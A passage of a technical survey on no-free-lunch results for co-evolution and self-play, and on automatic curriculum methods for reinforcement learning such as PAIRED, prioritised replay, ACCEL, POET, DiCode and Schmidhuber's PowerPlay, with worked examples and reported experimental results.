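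The advantage persists even when the opponent cannot always find the worst reply. Wolpert and Macready let the opponent know only some of the four payoffs in the small example. After the training results described above, if the opponent knows one payoff, the champion can expect 5/8 from move 1 and 7/8 from move 2. If the opponent knows all four, the figures are 1/2 and 3/4. Move 2 is better by 1/4 whether the opponent knows one, two, three or all four payoffs. The champion's score depends on payoffs that training did not reveal, whether or not the opponent can fully exploit them.

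Wolpert and Macready loosely attribute the free lunch to equal weights on games not producing equal weights on guarantees, as the counts of 9, 3, 3 and 1 show. But these unequal weights alone would not make some searches perform better than others. The guarantees (1/2, 1) and (1, 1/2) contain the same values in a different order and have the same weight, which is Igel and Toussaint's condition for all searches to perform equally. That result would apply here if one query revealed a move's whole guarantee and the goal were to find the best guarantee. The free lunch arises because each training game reveals only one payoff, so a search can use the next game either to learn more about the same move or to try another.

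### Co-evolution without a champion, and other goals

The no-free-lunch theorem can still hold when there is competition. Wolpert and Macready model biological co-evolution as a group of species whose strategies and population frequencies together determine the frequencies at the next step. No species enters a final contest as a champion, so each species' score depends only on what happened during the process. The theorem then holds if the same combination of strategies and frequencies never recurs, which they consider a reasonable approximation.

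In this model, each species faces conditions that change in response to the other species, yet any two ways of choosing strategies perform equally well on average. That average covers every rule by which one set of frequencies could lead to the next, including rules unlike those of any real ecology. The result therefore implies little about how well real species adapt, but it shows that changing opponents are not enough to produce a free lunch.

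Service and Tauritz (2008), in *A No-free-lunch Framework for Coevolution*, classified co-evolutionary methods by their solution concept, which defines what counts as a solution. One such concept is the best guarantee. They found a free lunch under a more demanding concept, in which a solution must do at least as well as every rival on every test. Some problems have no such solution. In two of the 16 games, for example, each move does better than the other against one of the replies, so neither qualifies.

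*Free Lunches in Pareto Coevolution* later extended the result to Pareto co-evolution, which seeks candidates that no other candidate dominates. One candidate dominates another if it does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. If each of two candidates has beaten the other on some test, neither can dominate the other, and a search can skip their remaining tests. As with guarantees, a partial result can make further queries pointless, so a method that skips those queries does better than one that makes them.

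### A no-free-lunch theorem for equilibria

With other goals, the algorithms can tie again. Lehre and Lin, in *No Free Lunch Theorem and Black-Box Complexity Analysis for Adversarial Optimisation* (2024), consider zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Each game has as many moves as replies and exactly one pure Nash equilibrium, a move and reply where neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. The set of games must be closed under permutation, so that relabelling the moves, the replies or both always gives a game in the set.

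They measure a search by how many different pairs it tries before it tries one containing either the equilibrium move or the equilibrium reply. They conclude that, under equal weights, this number has the same expected value for every method. The proof is by induction. If the first pair contains neither part of the equilibrium, removing its move and its reply leaves a smaller game with the same equilibrium. Relabelling makes all the possible smaller problems equivalent, so it does not matter which pair the search tried first.

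The theorem is stated for every method, but this proof seems to cover only those that never repeat a move or reply. In a three-by-three game, the equilibrium is equally likely to be in any of the nine positions. A search that tries (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) in order needs 14/9 tries on average to reach the equilibrium's row or column. A search that tries (1, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3) needs 15/9, because after its first try it checks only one new column at a time and no new row. The tie therefore seems to hold for fewer methods than Lehre and Lin claim, though still for a large class of searches.

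Their result is compatible with Wolpert and Macready's, even though both concern the same champion. At a pure equilibrium (x*, r*) of a zero-sum game, r* is the reply that leaves x* with its lowest payoff, and no other move does better than x* against r*. Therefore x* also has the highest guaranteed payoff.

The two analyses score methods differently. Wolpert and Macready give a method a fixed number of training games, then measure the guarantee of the champion it chooses on incomplete evidence. Lehre and Lin count the tries until the search first reaches part of the equilibrium, whether or not the method can recognise it. Their count doesn't depend on a rule for choosing a champion, and a method gets no credit for a champion that is nearly as good as the equilibrium move. They also require the opponent's half of the equilibrium as part of the solution, whereas the best guarantee concerns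 only the champion.

Structure can help in games as it does in ordinary search. Lehre and Lin describe a voting game in which each side has n members who vote for or against a proposal, and so has 2ⁿ strategies. If the payoff depends only on which side has more votes in favour, a suitable method can find the equilibrium in a number of queries proportional to n, even when it is hidden which votes count as favourable. But another family of voting games, where one side's votes make no difference when they are nearly balanced, takes exponentially many queries.

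### The conservation-of-information objection

Ewert and Marks (2017), in *Conservation of Information in Coevolutionary Searches*, argue that co-evolution still needs prior knowledge even when there are free lunches. The paper appeared in *BIO-Complexity*, a journal associated with the intelligent-design movement, which holds that living things show signs of deliberate design. William Dembski, a prominent member of that movement, had used the no-free-lunch theorems to argue against unguided evolution, and his *Fitness among competitive agents* was a reply to Wolpert and Macready. According to Wikipedia's *No-free-lunch theorem*, Wolpert said that Dembski misapplied the theorems and called his treatment of them "written in jello". Ewert and Marks's paper does not mention design in nature, and its mathematics can be judged separately from the movement's claims.

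Ewert and Marks distinguish a full query, which reveals how a candidate does on every test, from a partial query, which reveals its result on one. If every possible table of results has equal weight, all methods that use full queries perform equally. For any method that uses partial queries, some method that makes the same number of full queries does at least as well, because each full query reveals everything the partial query would. Methods that use partial queries therefore cannot outperform those that use full ones, and Ewert and Marks conclude that co-evolution remains subject to the no-free-lunch theorem.

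One of their examples is a search for an insecticide that kills ten kinds of pest. Each candidate has an independent chance of 1/2 of killing each pest, so a random guess succeeds about 0.1% of the time. With 100 partial queries, each testing one candidate on one pest, a search that tests 100 candidates once each succeeds about 0.2% of the time, and one that runs all ten tests on each of ten candidates succeeds about 1.1% of the time. Dropping each candidate after its first failure raises the success rate to about 5%, roughly the same as with 51 full queries, which each test a candidate on all ten pests. With 100 full queries, the success rate is about 9%.

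Full queries are better in this example, but among the three methods with partial queries, the best succeeds about 25 times as often as the worst. Neither starts with any information about which insecticides work. Ewert and Marks accept this and state that the published free lunches remain valid. Their theorem compares partial queries with full queries, which are more informative but which a self-play program usually cannot make. For checkers, a full query would mean playing a program against every possible opponent.

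Their broader point, that self-play needs prior knowledge in a very large space, is stronger. A search that makes Q full queries for a rare target is at most about Q times as likely to succeed as one random guess. If one candidate in 10^30 is acceptable, a billion queries give about a one in 10^21 chance of success, and partial queries cannot improve on that. Wolpert and Macready's results are consistent with this, since even the depth search's guarantee falls towards zero as the number of replies grows.

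Ewert and Marks also point out that successful co-evolutionary programs have had built-in knowledge. A well-known checkers program used look-ahead search and an input for the difference in piece count. An early project that evolved sorting networks, which sort a list through a fixed series of comparisons, started every candidate with 32 comparisons taken from the best known designs. AlphaZero, a later program that learned board games by self-play, also had the rules and a search procedure from the start.

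These programs illustrate that a learner needs a bias suited to its task, but they do not show that designers have to supply all of it. In checkers, similar positions often call for similar play, so a program can learn part of its bias from the games it plays.

### The same games with another score

Ewert and Marks's examples also show that the better method depends on the solution concept. The insecticide has to pass every test, so it is better to keep testing a candidate until it fails. When the aim is instead to find the one candidate among 1,000 that is best on all ten tests, if there is one, it is better to test more candidates once each. Running one test on each of 100 candidates finds it 10% of the time, because a candidate that is best on every test is also best on that one. Running all ten tests on each of ten candidates finds it only 1% of the time.

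The 16 games give a direct check on whether the free lunch comes from the learner's control of its own training data. Suppose the observer scores a method by the best payoff the method saw in two different training games, instead of by its champion's guarantee. Whichever pairs the method tries, it sees two payoffs of 1/2 in four of the 16 games and at least one payoff of 1 in the other twelve. Every method therefore averages 7/8, including the depth and breadth searches that differed when the score was the guarantee. The games and the learner's freedom to choose its practice have not changed, so the free lunch must come from the solution concept and the score built on it, not from self-generated data as such.

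A free lunch also does not raise the best possible score. No method can have an average guarantee above 23/32 across the 16 games, because even a player who knows every payoff gets no more than that. Choosing training games well can help a learner reach this limit with less practice, but cannot help it exceed the limit while the games, their weights and the score stay fixed.

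## Curricula that choose or build the next task

In Wolpert and Macready's small games, choosing the training games well let the learner reach its limit with less practice. Automatic curricula apply the same idea to mazes, obstacle courses and video games, which have too many possible cases to try them all. A program picks levels from a space a designer has defined, alters old levels, or writes new ones as code, and it adjusts its choices to the learner's skill. The training distribution therefore keeps changing, so researchers mostly measure the learner's progress on levels that the curriculum does not control.

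### Choosing from a fixed space of levels

The learners in this section use reinforcement learning. They act, receive rewards and adjust their policy, the rule that turns their observations into a next action. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) introduced the usual name for the problem of supplying such a learner with levels, "unsupervised environment design", in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. A designer provides a simulator with some settings left open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze. Filling in these settings, θ, gives a level. A teacher program chooses levels for a student with policy π to maximise a utility U(π, θ).

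Let V(π, θ) be the expected return, or total reward, of the student's policy π on level θ, and let π* be the best policy for that level. Three utilities correspond to three old rules for making decisions under ignorance.

| Teacher's utility | Levels it favours | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| A constant, C | None in particular | Insufficient reason (Laplace) |
| −V(π, θ) | Those where the student does worst | Maximin (Wald) |
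| V(π*, θ) − V(π, θ), the regret | Those where the student falls furthest short of the best possible return | Minimax regret (Savage) |

If the teacher's utility is constant, any distribution of levels maximises it. The convention, which *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) also follows, is for the teacher to sample levels uniformly at random. In a maze, randomly placed walls seldom form corridors, so the student gets little practice at finding its way through them.

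A teacher that minimises the student's return has the opposite fault, because it can wall off the goal. It targets the guarantee from the previous section, the lowest return that an opponent could force. If the space contains an impossible maze with a return of zero, and no maze gives less, then every policy has a guarantee of zero, and the guarantee can't be used to distinguish good navigators from bad ones. Regret, the shortfall from the best possible return, avoids this problem because it is zero for every policy on an unsolvable maze. But computing regret requires the best policy for each level, which is usually unknown.

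### PAIRED and its guarantee

Dennis and colleagues used a second student to estimate regret. Their method, PAIRED, trains three neural networks: a generator that builds levels, a protagonist (the student the method is meant to train) and an antagonist (the second student). Each round has four steps.

1. The generator builds a maze one object at a time, placing the student's starting point, then the goal, then the walls.
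2. Both students attempt the maze several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. All three networks learn from the result. The generator and the antagonist receive the regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

Neither student earns any reward on an impossible maze, so the generator earns none either. Suppose the protagonist fails two other mazes, while the antagonist earns 0.9 on a short one and 0.6 on a long one because faster solutions earn more reward. The generator gets 0.9 for the short maze and 0.6 for the long one, so it has an incentive to build the easiest maze that the protagonist cannot yet solve. Once the protagonist learns that maze, the regret disappears and the generator has to build a harder one.

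The antagonist provides the corrective information in this loop, because its success shows that a level is solvable. But if neither student can solve a solvable maze, the estimated regret is zero, however large the true regret is, and the generator gets no reward for that maze.

Dennis and colleagues proved that under two conditions the protagonist ends up with a minimax-regret policy, one whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible:

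- The three networks are in a Nash equilibrium.
- The generator and the antagonist are jointly playing their best response to the protagonist.

The proof assumes that training reaches an equilibrium and that the generator and antagonist act as a single player in a zero-sum game against the protagonist, which lets it apply the minimax theorem. Neither assumption is sure to hold in practice, since several networks learning at once may never settle. Without the second assumption, Dennis and colleagues could show only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly.

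Dennis and colleagues show that a policy that minimises its largest regret solves every solvable level if two further premises hold, but it may not otherwise. The gap in reward between the worst success and the best failure must be larger than the spread of rewards among successes or among failures, and there must be a single policy that succeeds wherever success is possible. Failing a solvable level then gives a regret of at least the gap, while the regret of the policy that succeeds wherever possible never exceeds the spread. Parker-Holder and colleagues summarise the result as a guarantee that a student at equilibrium could solve all solvable environments, but they leave out the premise that one policy can do so.

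The tests used human-designed mazes that the students had never seen. PAIRED's students solved Labyrinth in 40% of trials and Maze in 18%. The rates were 10% and 0% with the return-minimising teacher, and 0% on both mazes with random levels. Every method was tested on the same mazes, so PAIRED's higher rates reflect a gain in ability rather than a change in the task. The 18% rate also shows that training fell well short of producing a student that solves every solvable maze.

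### Replaying and editing levels

Training a generator is difficult because it places many objects before it receives any reward. Prioritised level replay, which dates from 2021, does without one. It samples levels at random, lets the student attempt them, scores each and stores the levels with the highest scores. The student then practises on stored levels. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, give the probability of replaying level i as

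P(i) = (1 − τ) · (1/rᵢ)^(1/β) / Σ (1/rⱼ)^(1/β) + τ · aᵢ / Σ aⱼ,

where rᵢ is the level's rank by score, aᵢ is the time since it last came up, and the sums run over all stored levels. The number β sets how strongly the method favours high ranks, and τ sets how much weight goes to levels that have waited a long time.

Suppose three stored levels rank first, second and third by score, and they last came up 1, 2 and 7 rounds ago. With β = 1 and τ = 0.3, their probabilities are about 0.41, 0.25 and 0.34. The third level is more likely to come up next than the second because more rounds have passed since it last came up, and its score may be out of date now that the student has changed.

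The scores are meant to approximate regret without a second student. Positive value loss measures how much better the student did than it had predicted, ignoring the steps on which it did worse. Maximum Monte Carlo is the student's highest return so far on the level minus its current prediction. Both scores depend on the student's own predictions, so errors in those predictions will distort the curriculum.

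In the robust version of replay, the student attempts random levels only so the program can score them, and it learns only from stored levels. Parker-Holder and colleagues cite a proof that this version also gives a minimax-regret policy at equilibrium. The student can therefore do better by learning from less of its experience, at least if the scores are good enough.

Random sampling becomes less useful as the student improves, because fewer random levels are still challenging. Parker-Holder and colleagues' method, ACCEL, therefore edits levels that have already proved useful. It starts from empty rooms. After the student has practised on a stored level, ACCEL adds or removes a few walls or moves the goal, tests the student on the edited level, and stores that level if the level's score is high. This relies on the assumption that a small edit to a high-regret level usually produces another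 high-regret level.

ACCEL's aggregate solve rate on the hand-designed test mazes was close to 100%, compared with less than 80% for replay alone. Parker-Holder and colleagues report that ACCEL's levels for a simulated walking robot became about as complex as those of POET, an earlier evolutionary method, with less than 0.05% of the interactions. They left a full comparison with such methods to later work because it would require too much computation.

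*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) reports that several changes to PAIRED, including a reward for varied behaviour in the generator and both students, improved its performance to a level comparable to that of the replay methods.

### Regret that the student cannot reduce

In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) studied the case where no single policy can succeed everywhere. Their example has two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the student. The goal is at the left end of the bar in one maze and at the right end in the other. The student gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for choosing the wrong end.

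If the student turns left with probability q, its expected return in the left-hand maze is 2q − 1. The best possible return is 1, so its regret there is 2(1 − q). In the right-hand maze its regret is 2q. The larger regret is smallest when q is 1/2, where both equal 1, so more practice cannot bring it below 1.

Suppose the space also contains ordinary mazes that give a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. Regret on these mazes is at most 0.9, so a teacher that maximises regret will end up sampling each T-maze half the time and never sampling the ordinary mazes. A student that guesses in the T-mazes and fails in all the ordinary ones still has a minimax-regret policy, because its largest regret is 1 and no policy can have a lower maximum. The student could still learn to solve the ordinary mazes, but the teacher no longer offers them. Beukman and colleagues call this regret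 stagnation.

Their repair breaks the tie among minimax-regret policies. After solving the original game, it holds the student's behaviour fixed in every situation that could arise on the levels the teacher used. It then minimises the largest regret on the remaining levels, and repeats the process until none remain. They proved that the student keeps its original minimax-regret guarantee and that no round raises the largest regret on the remaining levels. The method uses a stricter solution concept but leaves the set of levels and the rewards unchanged.

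In one experiment, the student had to pull the correct one of 64 levers, and the teacher could reveal the answer or hide it. The reward was 1 for the correct lever and −1 for a wrong one, or ten times as much when the answer was hidden. Guessing a hidden answer leaves a regret of about 19.7, while regret is at most 2 when the answer is visible. Students trained with ordinary replay found the hidden answer about once in 64 tries, the best possible rate, but they had seen so few visible answers that they failed on those too. With the repair, students did equally well on hidden answers and always pulled the correct lever when the answer was visible.

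Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to produce stagnation, which they acknowledge has not caused much trouble in earlier benchmarks. They suggest one reason is that practical methods only estimate regret, and the errors keep the teacher from settling on levels where the student can't improve. Their algorithm also requires identifying which observations could have come from earlier levels, which is easy in a T-maze but would be hard in a complex simulator. Their theorems, like the guarantee for PAIRED, hold only at equilibrium.

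### The learnability score

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) asked whether the practical estimates select useful levels. They compared the estimates with the learnability score p(1 − p), where p is the student's success rate on a level. Here p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and gives the student something to learn from, and 1 − p is the room left for improvement. The product is also the variance of the score on a single attempt, with success scored as 1 and failure as 0.

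| Success rate p | Learnability p(1 − p) | Regret 1 − p, if the level is solvable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Regret and learnability are both zero on a level the student has mastered. They differ most on a solvable level that the student always fails. Regret is highest there because the student could in principle improve a great deal, while learnability is zero because the student has no successes to learn from.

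Rutherford and colleagues took 2,500 levels from a simulated robot-navigation task, spread evenly across success rates from 0 to 1, and computed each score. Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with learnability and correlated only slightly with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it was so noisy that it also prioritized levels the student had already solved, which wasted part of the student's practice. They think the likely cause is that the student sees only a little of its surroundings and so predicts its own returns badly.

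In its default form, the alternative from Rutherford and colleagues tests the student on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability, p(1 − p), trains for a while on an even mix of these and fresh random levels, and then repeats the selection. It outperformed replay and ACCEL on the worst-case tests in the single-robot task. When they instead used true regret, 1 − p, to select among levels known to be solvable, the student did about as well as with learnability. This suggests that the theory of regret is sound but the estimates of regret are poor. The same 1 − p score performed badly when the selection could include unsolvable levels, because it is highest on those levels.

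To get these results, Rutherford and colleagues drew 10,000 random solvable levels, found the small percentage on which each trained student did worst, and measured its success on those levels again. Each student therefore faced a different evaluation distribution, chosen by the same rule from the same pool. When they averaged over all the levels in the single-robot task, the methods performed similarly. The better curriculum's advantage was on the levels where its student was weakest, which an equally weighted average can hide.

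Learnability is also flawed, because it can be high when there is nothing left to learn. In the T-mazes, a student that guesses has a success rate of 1/2 on each, so both mazes get the highest possible score, 0.25. Mitsides and colleagues describe the same weakness for levels whose outcome depends on chance. They suggest also measuring how fast the success rate is changing, which would be zero on such levels.

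The best utility also depends on the student's task. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) trains agents for a cooking game in which two players share a reward. Its teacher favours the kitchens and partners with which the agent gets the least reward, much like the return-minimising teacher that built impossible mazes. On five unseen kitchens, with a program that imitates human players as the partner, this teacher produced better agents than one that used regret. Impossible levels were probably not a problem because the researchers had used a path-finding program to check that the layouts of their 6,000 training kitchens were solvable. PAIRED has to get that information from its second student.

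The methods in this family adapt which levels the student sees, but a person has fixed the space of levels, the simulator, the rewards and the teacher's utility. ACCEL's mazes become intricate, yet each still consists only of walls, a start and a goal. A student that could solve every such maze would learn nothing more from this curriculum, however well ACCEL chose the levels.

### Obstacle courses that evolve with the walkers

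The methods described so far train one student. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) trains a population of up to 20, each a controller for a simulated two-legged robot paired with its own obstacle course. The robot earns reward for moving forward and loses 100 points if it falls. A course counts as solved when the robot reaches the end with a score of at least 230. POET begins with flat ground and an untrained controller, then repeats four steps, running the third every time and the others only at intervals.

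1. **Mutate.** POET picks courses on which the paired robot scores at least 200 and makes up to 512 altered copies. The alterations change the height of stumps, the width of gaps, the height and number of steps, or the roughness of the ground.
2. **Filter.** It tests a copy of the parent's controller on each new course and discards the course if the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). It gives priority to novel courses, and the oldest ones drop out when the population is full.
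3. **Optimise.** For each course, it tries 512 slightly altered versions of the controller and shifts the controller's settings towards those that scored well.
4. **Transfer.** It tries controllers from other courses on each course and replaces the current one if a newcomer does better.

An earlier method that evolved mazes together with maze-solvers kept a maze only if at least one current solver could complete it. POET also keeps courses that no robot can finish yet, as long as the first attempt gets far enough to suggest that practice will help.

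Wang and colleagues then took difficult courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new controllers directly on them with the same optimiser. The best scores from five runs on each course were 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on one with rough ground and 13.6 on one with high stumps. The new controllers learned to walk up to the first serious obstacle and stop, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling.

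A second comparison used an ordinary curriculum, which started on flat ground and raised the difficulty step by step towards the target course. It had as many optimisation steps as POET had used on the sequence of courses and transfers that led to POET's solution. The curriculum often reached the easiest class of target but fell well short of the harder ones.

Wang and colleagues used target courses that POET had already solved, so the comparison cannot show that POET would reach a course chosen in advance, and they say that POET does not guarantee this. The ordinary curriculum's budget also leaves out the computation POET used on the rest of its population, and a full POET run took about ten days on 256 processor cores. Even so, each target was the same fixed task for every controller, and training on a changing distribution led to scores that direct training did not reach with the computation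 allowed.

Transfer seems to explain much of the difference. In one run, the robot on flat ground had learned to shuffle along on its knees. POET copied its controller to a new course with small stumps, where over several hundred rounds it learned to stand up and jump. POET then copied the improved controller back to the flat course. With the same amount of computation, the kneeling robot scored 309 on flat ground, while the upright one scored 349. More practice on flat ground alone did not substantially change the kneeling gait, so the improvement came from practising on a different course.

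In each of three full runs, POET made roughly 19,000 attempts to replace a controller, and about half succeeded. When Wang and colleagues switched transfer off, POET solved none of the courses in the most difficult class.

Many of those replacements may have been between similar courses. Dharna, Hoover and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula*, using PINSKY, a version of POET for a game where the player must find a key, avoid or kill monsters and reach a door. They grouped similar levels into clusters, which they called species, and traced how controllers moved between them. Transfer between species was rare but crucial to the system's success, so a high overall rate of transfer is a poor guide to which transfers matter.

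PINSKY also needed a different filter, because many of its possible levels cannot be won and the score is a poor guide to progress, since a player can earn more by killing monsters than by leaving through the door. Dharna and colleagues rejected a level as too easy if a player making random moves could win it, and as too hard if a planning program with 40 milliseconds per move could not. The planner can simulate the game ahead, which the learners cannot, so the curriculum uses information from outside their experience. The planner also limits how hard the curriculum can get, because a level it cannot win never becomes a training task, even if a better player could win it.

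*Enhanced POET* (2020) says the original POET system still had difficulty balancing creativity with optimisation. It measures progress by counting the new environments that a run creates and solves. This count suits a process with no target, but it could also rise through endless variations of similar difficulty, so it depends heavily on how "new" is defined.

Wang and colleagues argued that no amount of competition at a fixed task such as Go will produce a machine that writes poetry, and that environments must also change, ultimately including the reward function. POET changes only its courses and keeps the same simulator, reward for walking forward, list of obstacles and filter thresholds. It also caps the course settings, for example limiting the width of a gap to 10. With more computation, POET could cover more of the possible courses, but it could not create tasks other than walking.

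### Levels written as programs

Language models can write an environment's code, so a curriculum is less restricted to a list of settings. OMNI-EPIC, which Faldor and colleagues presented in 2025, uses language models to write new environments as programs and to judge which tasks people would find interesting. This test of interest is a fixed part of the system and has roughly the same role as POET's novelty rule. Mitsides and colleagues, two of whom also worked on OMNI-EPIC, describe its environments as separate challenges that a learner can master in isolation. Their own system, DiCode, is meant to produce a sequence of levels, each preparing the learner for a later one.

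The target is Craftax, a video game in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and armour, and descends through increasingly dangerous floors. DiCode creates a level in four steps.

1. It selects a parent from an archive of earlier levels. The agent must succeed on the parent at least half the time, and on each of the parent's existing offspring less than a quarter of the time. Among eligible parents, the chance of selection is proportional to p(1 − p).
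2. A language model receives a description of the parent and the agent's results on it and on the full game, and writes a description of a new level.
3. The model turns the description into a Python program that sets the starting conditions, some of the game's rules and a goal.
4. The agent plays the level briefly, and DiCode discards programs that fail to run.

One generated level supplied workstations and extra resources for making iron armour. Once the agent became good at it, the model wrote a new level that removed this help and added to the goal.

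The agent spends 20% of its training in the full game and the rest on new and archived levels. Reaching a level's goal earns a bonus of at least twice the agent's current return in the full game. Without the bonus, the agent would collect easy rewards, such as those for eating, and ignore the goal. The language model could not then distinguish a level that is too hard from one the agent is not attempting.

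Mitsides and colleagues trained each method for two billion steps and tested it on 1,024 held-out game worlds. DiCode's average return was 48.55, about 17% higher than the best alternative's 41.59. Its agents made iron armour in 47% of games, compared with 15% for the best alternative, and reached the second floor in 32%, compared with 9%. They also defeated gnome warriors, a type of enemy, in 15% of games, which agents trained by the other methods never did.

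The best alternative to DiCode was the same learning algorithm with no curriculum. Replay and the learnability method of Rutherford and colleagues did no better, perhaps because they could choose only the random seeds that set the terrain. Changing the terrain cannot give a beginner armour or weaken an enemy. Tests that removed parts of DiCode also suggest this explanation.

| Version of DiCode | Average return |
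|---|---|
| Full system | 48.55 |
| Parents chosen at random | 46.44 |
| Language model with 80 billion parameters instead of 235 billion | 45.88 |
| Language model with 30 billion parameters | 44.38 |
| Model sets only the goal, not the starting conditions or rules | 42.82 |
| Model gets no information about the parent or the agent's results | 41.12 |

An agent trained on levels from a language model that had no information about the agent did no better than one trained without a curriculum. The improvement therefore depended on measuring what the agent could do, not only on writing varied tasks. Choosing parent levels at random lowered the average return only a little, but success against gnome warriors fell from 14.7% to 0.6%, so the order of levels mattered most for the hardest goals.

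The results also depended on the size of the language model, which had learned from human writing before the experiment. Mitsides and colleagues regard the model as a tool for generating experience, not as a source of supervision. It does not show the agent which moves to make, but its choice of stepping stones probably draws on what people have written about games and teaching. The two billion steps do not include the computation used to train or run the language model.

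DiCode's programs can change how much damage an enemy does or what opens the next floor, which is more than POET could alter. They still run on the Craftax engine through an interface that people wrote, and Mitsides and colleagues acknowledge that the model can configure this world but not invent entirely new mechanics. The target game, the prompts and the language model also stay fixed.

The agent's average success rate on the generated training levels stayed near 0.5 because the levels became harder as the agent improved. An agent that wasn't improving could have the same success rate if its levels stayed equally hard, so the evidence of improvement comes from the 1,024 test worlds, whose difficulty did not change with the agent.

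## Formal frameworks for inventing and solving new problems without end

The curricula in the last section drew their tasks from spaces that people had designed, such as mazes, obstacle courses and variations on Craftax. In *POWERPLAY*, Schmidhuber (2011) proposed a method in which a task can be any problem whose solution a computer can check. Such a method needs a rule for deciding which problems are worth adding. PowerPlay's rule depends only on what the learner can do, while later definitions of open-ended learning rely on an outside observer.

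### PowerPlay's acceptance test

PowerPlay searches for pairs, each made up of a new task and a change to the current problem solver. A task consists of a label that the solver can read and a procedure for deciding whether the solver has succeeded. The procedure can include limits on time and memory, so doing an old task faster can count as a new task. Starting from an initial solver S₀, each round i has four steps:

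1. A candidate program proposes a task Tᵢ.
2. It changes the current solver, Sᵢ₋₁, into a new one.
3. It tries to show that the old solver fails the new task, and that the new solver succeeds on this task and on every earlier one.
4. If it can show this, PowerPlay keeps the task and the new solver. Otherwise it undoes the change and tries another candidate.

The search starts with candidates that need little computation. The main version repeatedly doubles a time limit and gives each candidate of L bits a fraction 2^(−L) of that limit. When the limit is 1,024 steps, a 4-bit candidate gets 64 steps and a 10-bit candidate gets one. Those steps have to cover inventing the task, changing the solver and checking the result, so the winning task and solver change are short to describe and quick to check.

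A small example is a solver with two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1. It computes ax + by + c + dxy and outputs 1 if the result is above zero, and 0 otherwise. a, b, c and d all start at zero, so S₀ always outputs 0. Each task gives one pair of inputs and the required output.

| Proposed task | Change to the solver | Effect on earlier tasks | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| T₁: answer 1 to (1, 0) | a from 0 to 1 | No earlier tasks | Accept |
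| T₂: answer 1 to (0, 1) | c from 0 to 1 | Still solves T₁ | Accept |
| T₃: answer 0 to (0, 0) | c from 1 to 0 | Still solves T₁, forgets T₂ | Reject |
| T₃: answer 0 to (0, 0) | c from 1 to 0, b from 0 to 1 | Still solves T₁ and T₂ | Accept |
| T₄: answer 0 to (1, 1) | d from 0 to −2 | Still solves T₁, T₂ and T₃ | Accept |

The first attempt at T₃ fails because lowering c also resets the result for (0, 1) to zero. A candidate can also fail because its task is too easy. After T₁, for example, the solver already answers 1 to (1, 1), so PowerPlay would reject that as a new task.

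This run must end after T₄, because the four tasks determine the answer to every possible input. To continue forever, PowerPlay needs a solver that can grow as well as an infinite supply of tasks. A solver that fits in n bits has only 2ⁿ possible versions. PowerPlay can never return to an earlier version, because every later solver handles a task that the earlier one failed, so it can accept at most 2ⁿ − 1 tasks. For a neural network of any substantial size, this limit is too large to matter in practice.

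### The cost of remembering

The simplest way to check for forgetting is to retest every earlier task. Accepting the i-th task then takes i − 1 retests, and accepting n tasks takes n(n − 1)/2 in total. That is 6 retests for the four tasks in the example and 4,950 for a hundred tasks, excluding retests for rejected candidates.

Schmidhuber reduces the number of retests by keeping a list, for each part of the solver, of the tasks whose solutions use it. After a change, PowerPlay retests only the tasks listed for the parts that changed. In the example, c affects every answer, but a matters only when x is 1, b only when y is 1, and d only when both are 1. The four accepted changes therefore need 0, 1, 2 and 0 retests, or three in total instead of six.

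Because the search counts checking time, these lists also influence which changes it finds first. For T₂, the search could have raised b instead of c. That change would not have required retesting T₁, which does not use b, and it would also have left the answer to (0, 0) at 0, as T₃ requires. PowerPlay thus tends to divide the solver into parts that serve different tasks. In a stricter version, the solver can only add parts and never alter old ones, which makes forgetting impossible. In the simplest form of this version, however, each task label calls up its own new part, so the solver does not automatically generalise from one task to the next.

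### The 2012 experiments

Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2012) tested the method on two kinds of neural network in *First Experiments with POWERPLAY*. The first network labelled points in a square as 0 or 1. For each new task, PowerPlay picked a point and required the network to reverse its current label for that point. It spent about half of its search time simplifying the network by shrinking its weights. At first, a nearly straight line separated the two labels, but after a few tasks no straight line could separate them, and the boundary became increasingly curved. The small example goes through the same transition, since no choice of a, b and c solves all four tasks while d is zero.

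The second network moved a small window over a photograph, with higher resolution at the window's centre than at its edges. PowerPlay gave it a set of arbitrary numbers as a task label, and the network had to move the window (or not) and then halt. In eight hours on an ordinary PC, PowerPlay accepted 340 tasks. Of these, 67 added new skills, and the other 273 simplified the network or reduced the computation its existing solutions needed.

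The search tested changes to between one and fifteen connection weights at a time, but those that produced new skills altered only 2.9 of the 1,120 weights on average. A typical task used about 600 connections, so each new skill reused most of what the network had learned. This fits the prediction that PowerPlay favours changes that take little computation to check.

The 67 skills are harder to interpret because nobody outside the system had asked for any of them. PowerPlay recorded whatever internal state the network halted in as the goal for that label, and from then on the network had to reproduce it. The count is therefore the number of distinct behaviours the network could repeat on demand. Srivastava and colleagues hypothesised that a system that has run PowerPlay for a while will learn users' tasks faster, but they did not test the network on outside tasks and left the hypothesis for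 future work.

### What the acceptance test guarantees

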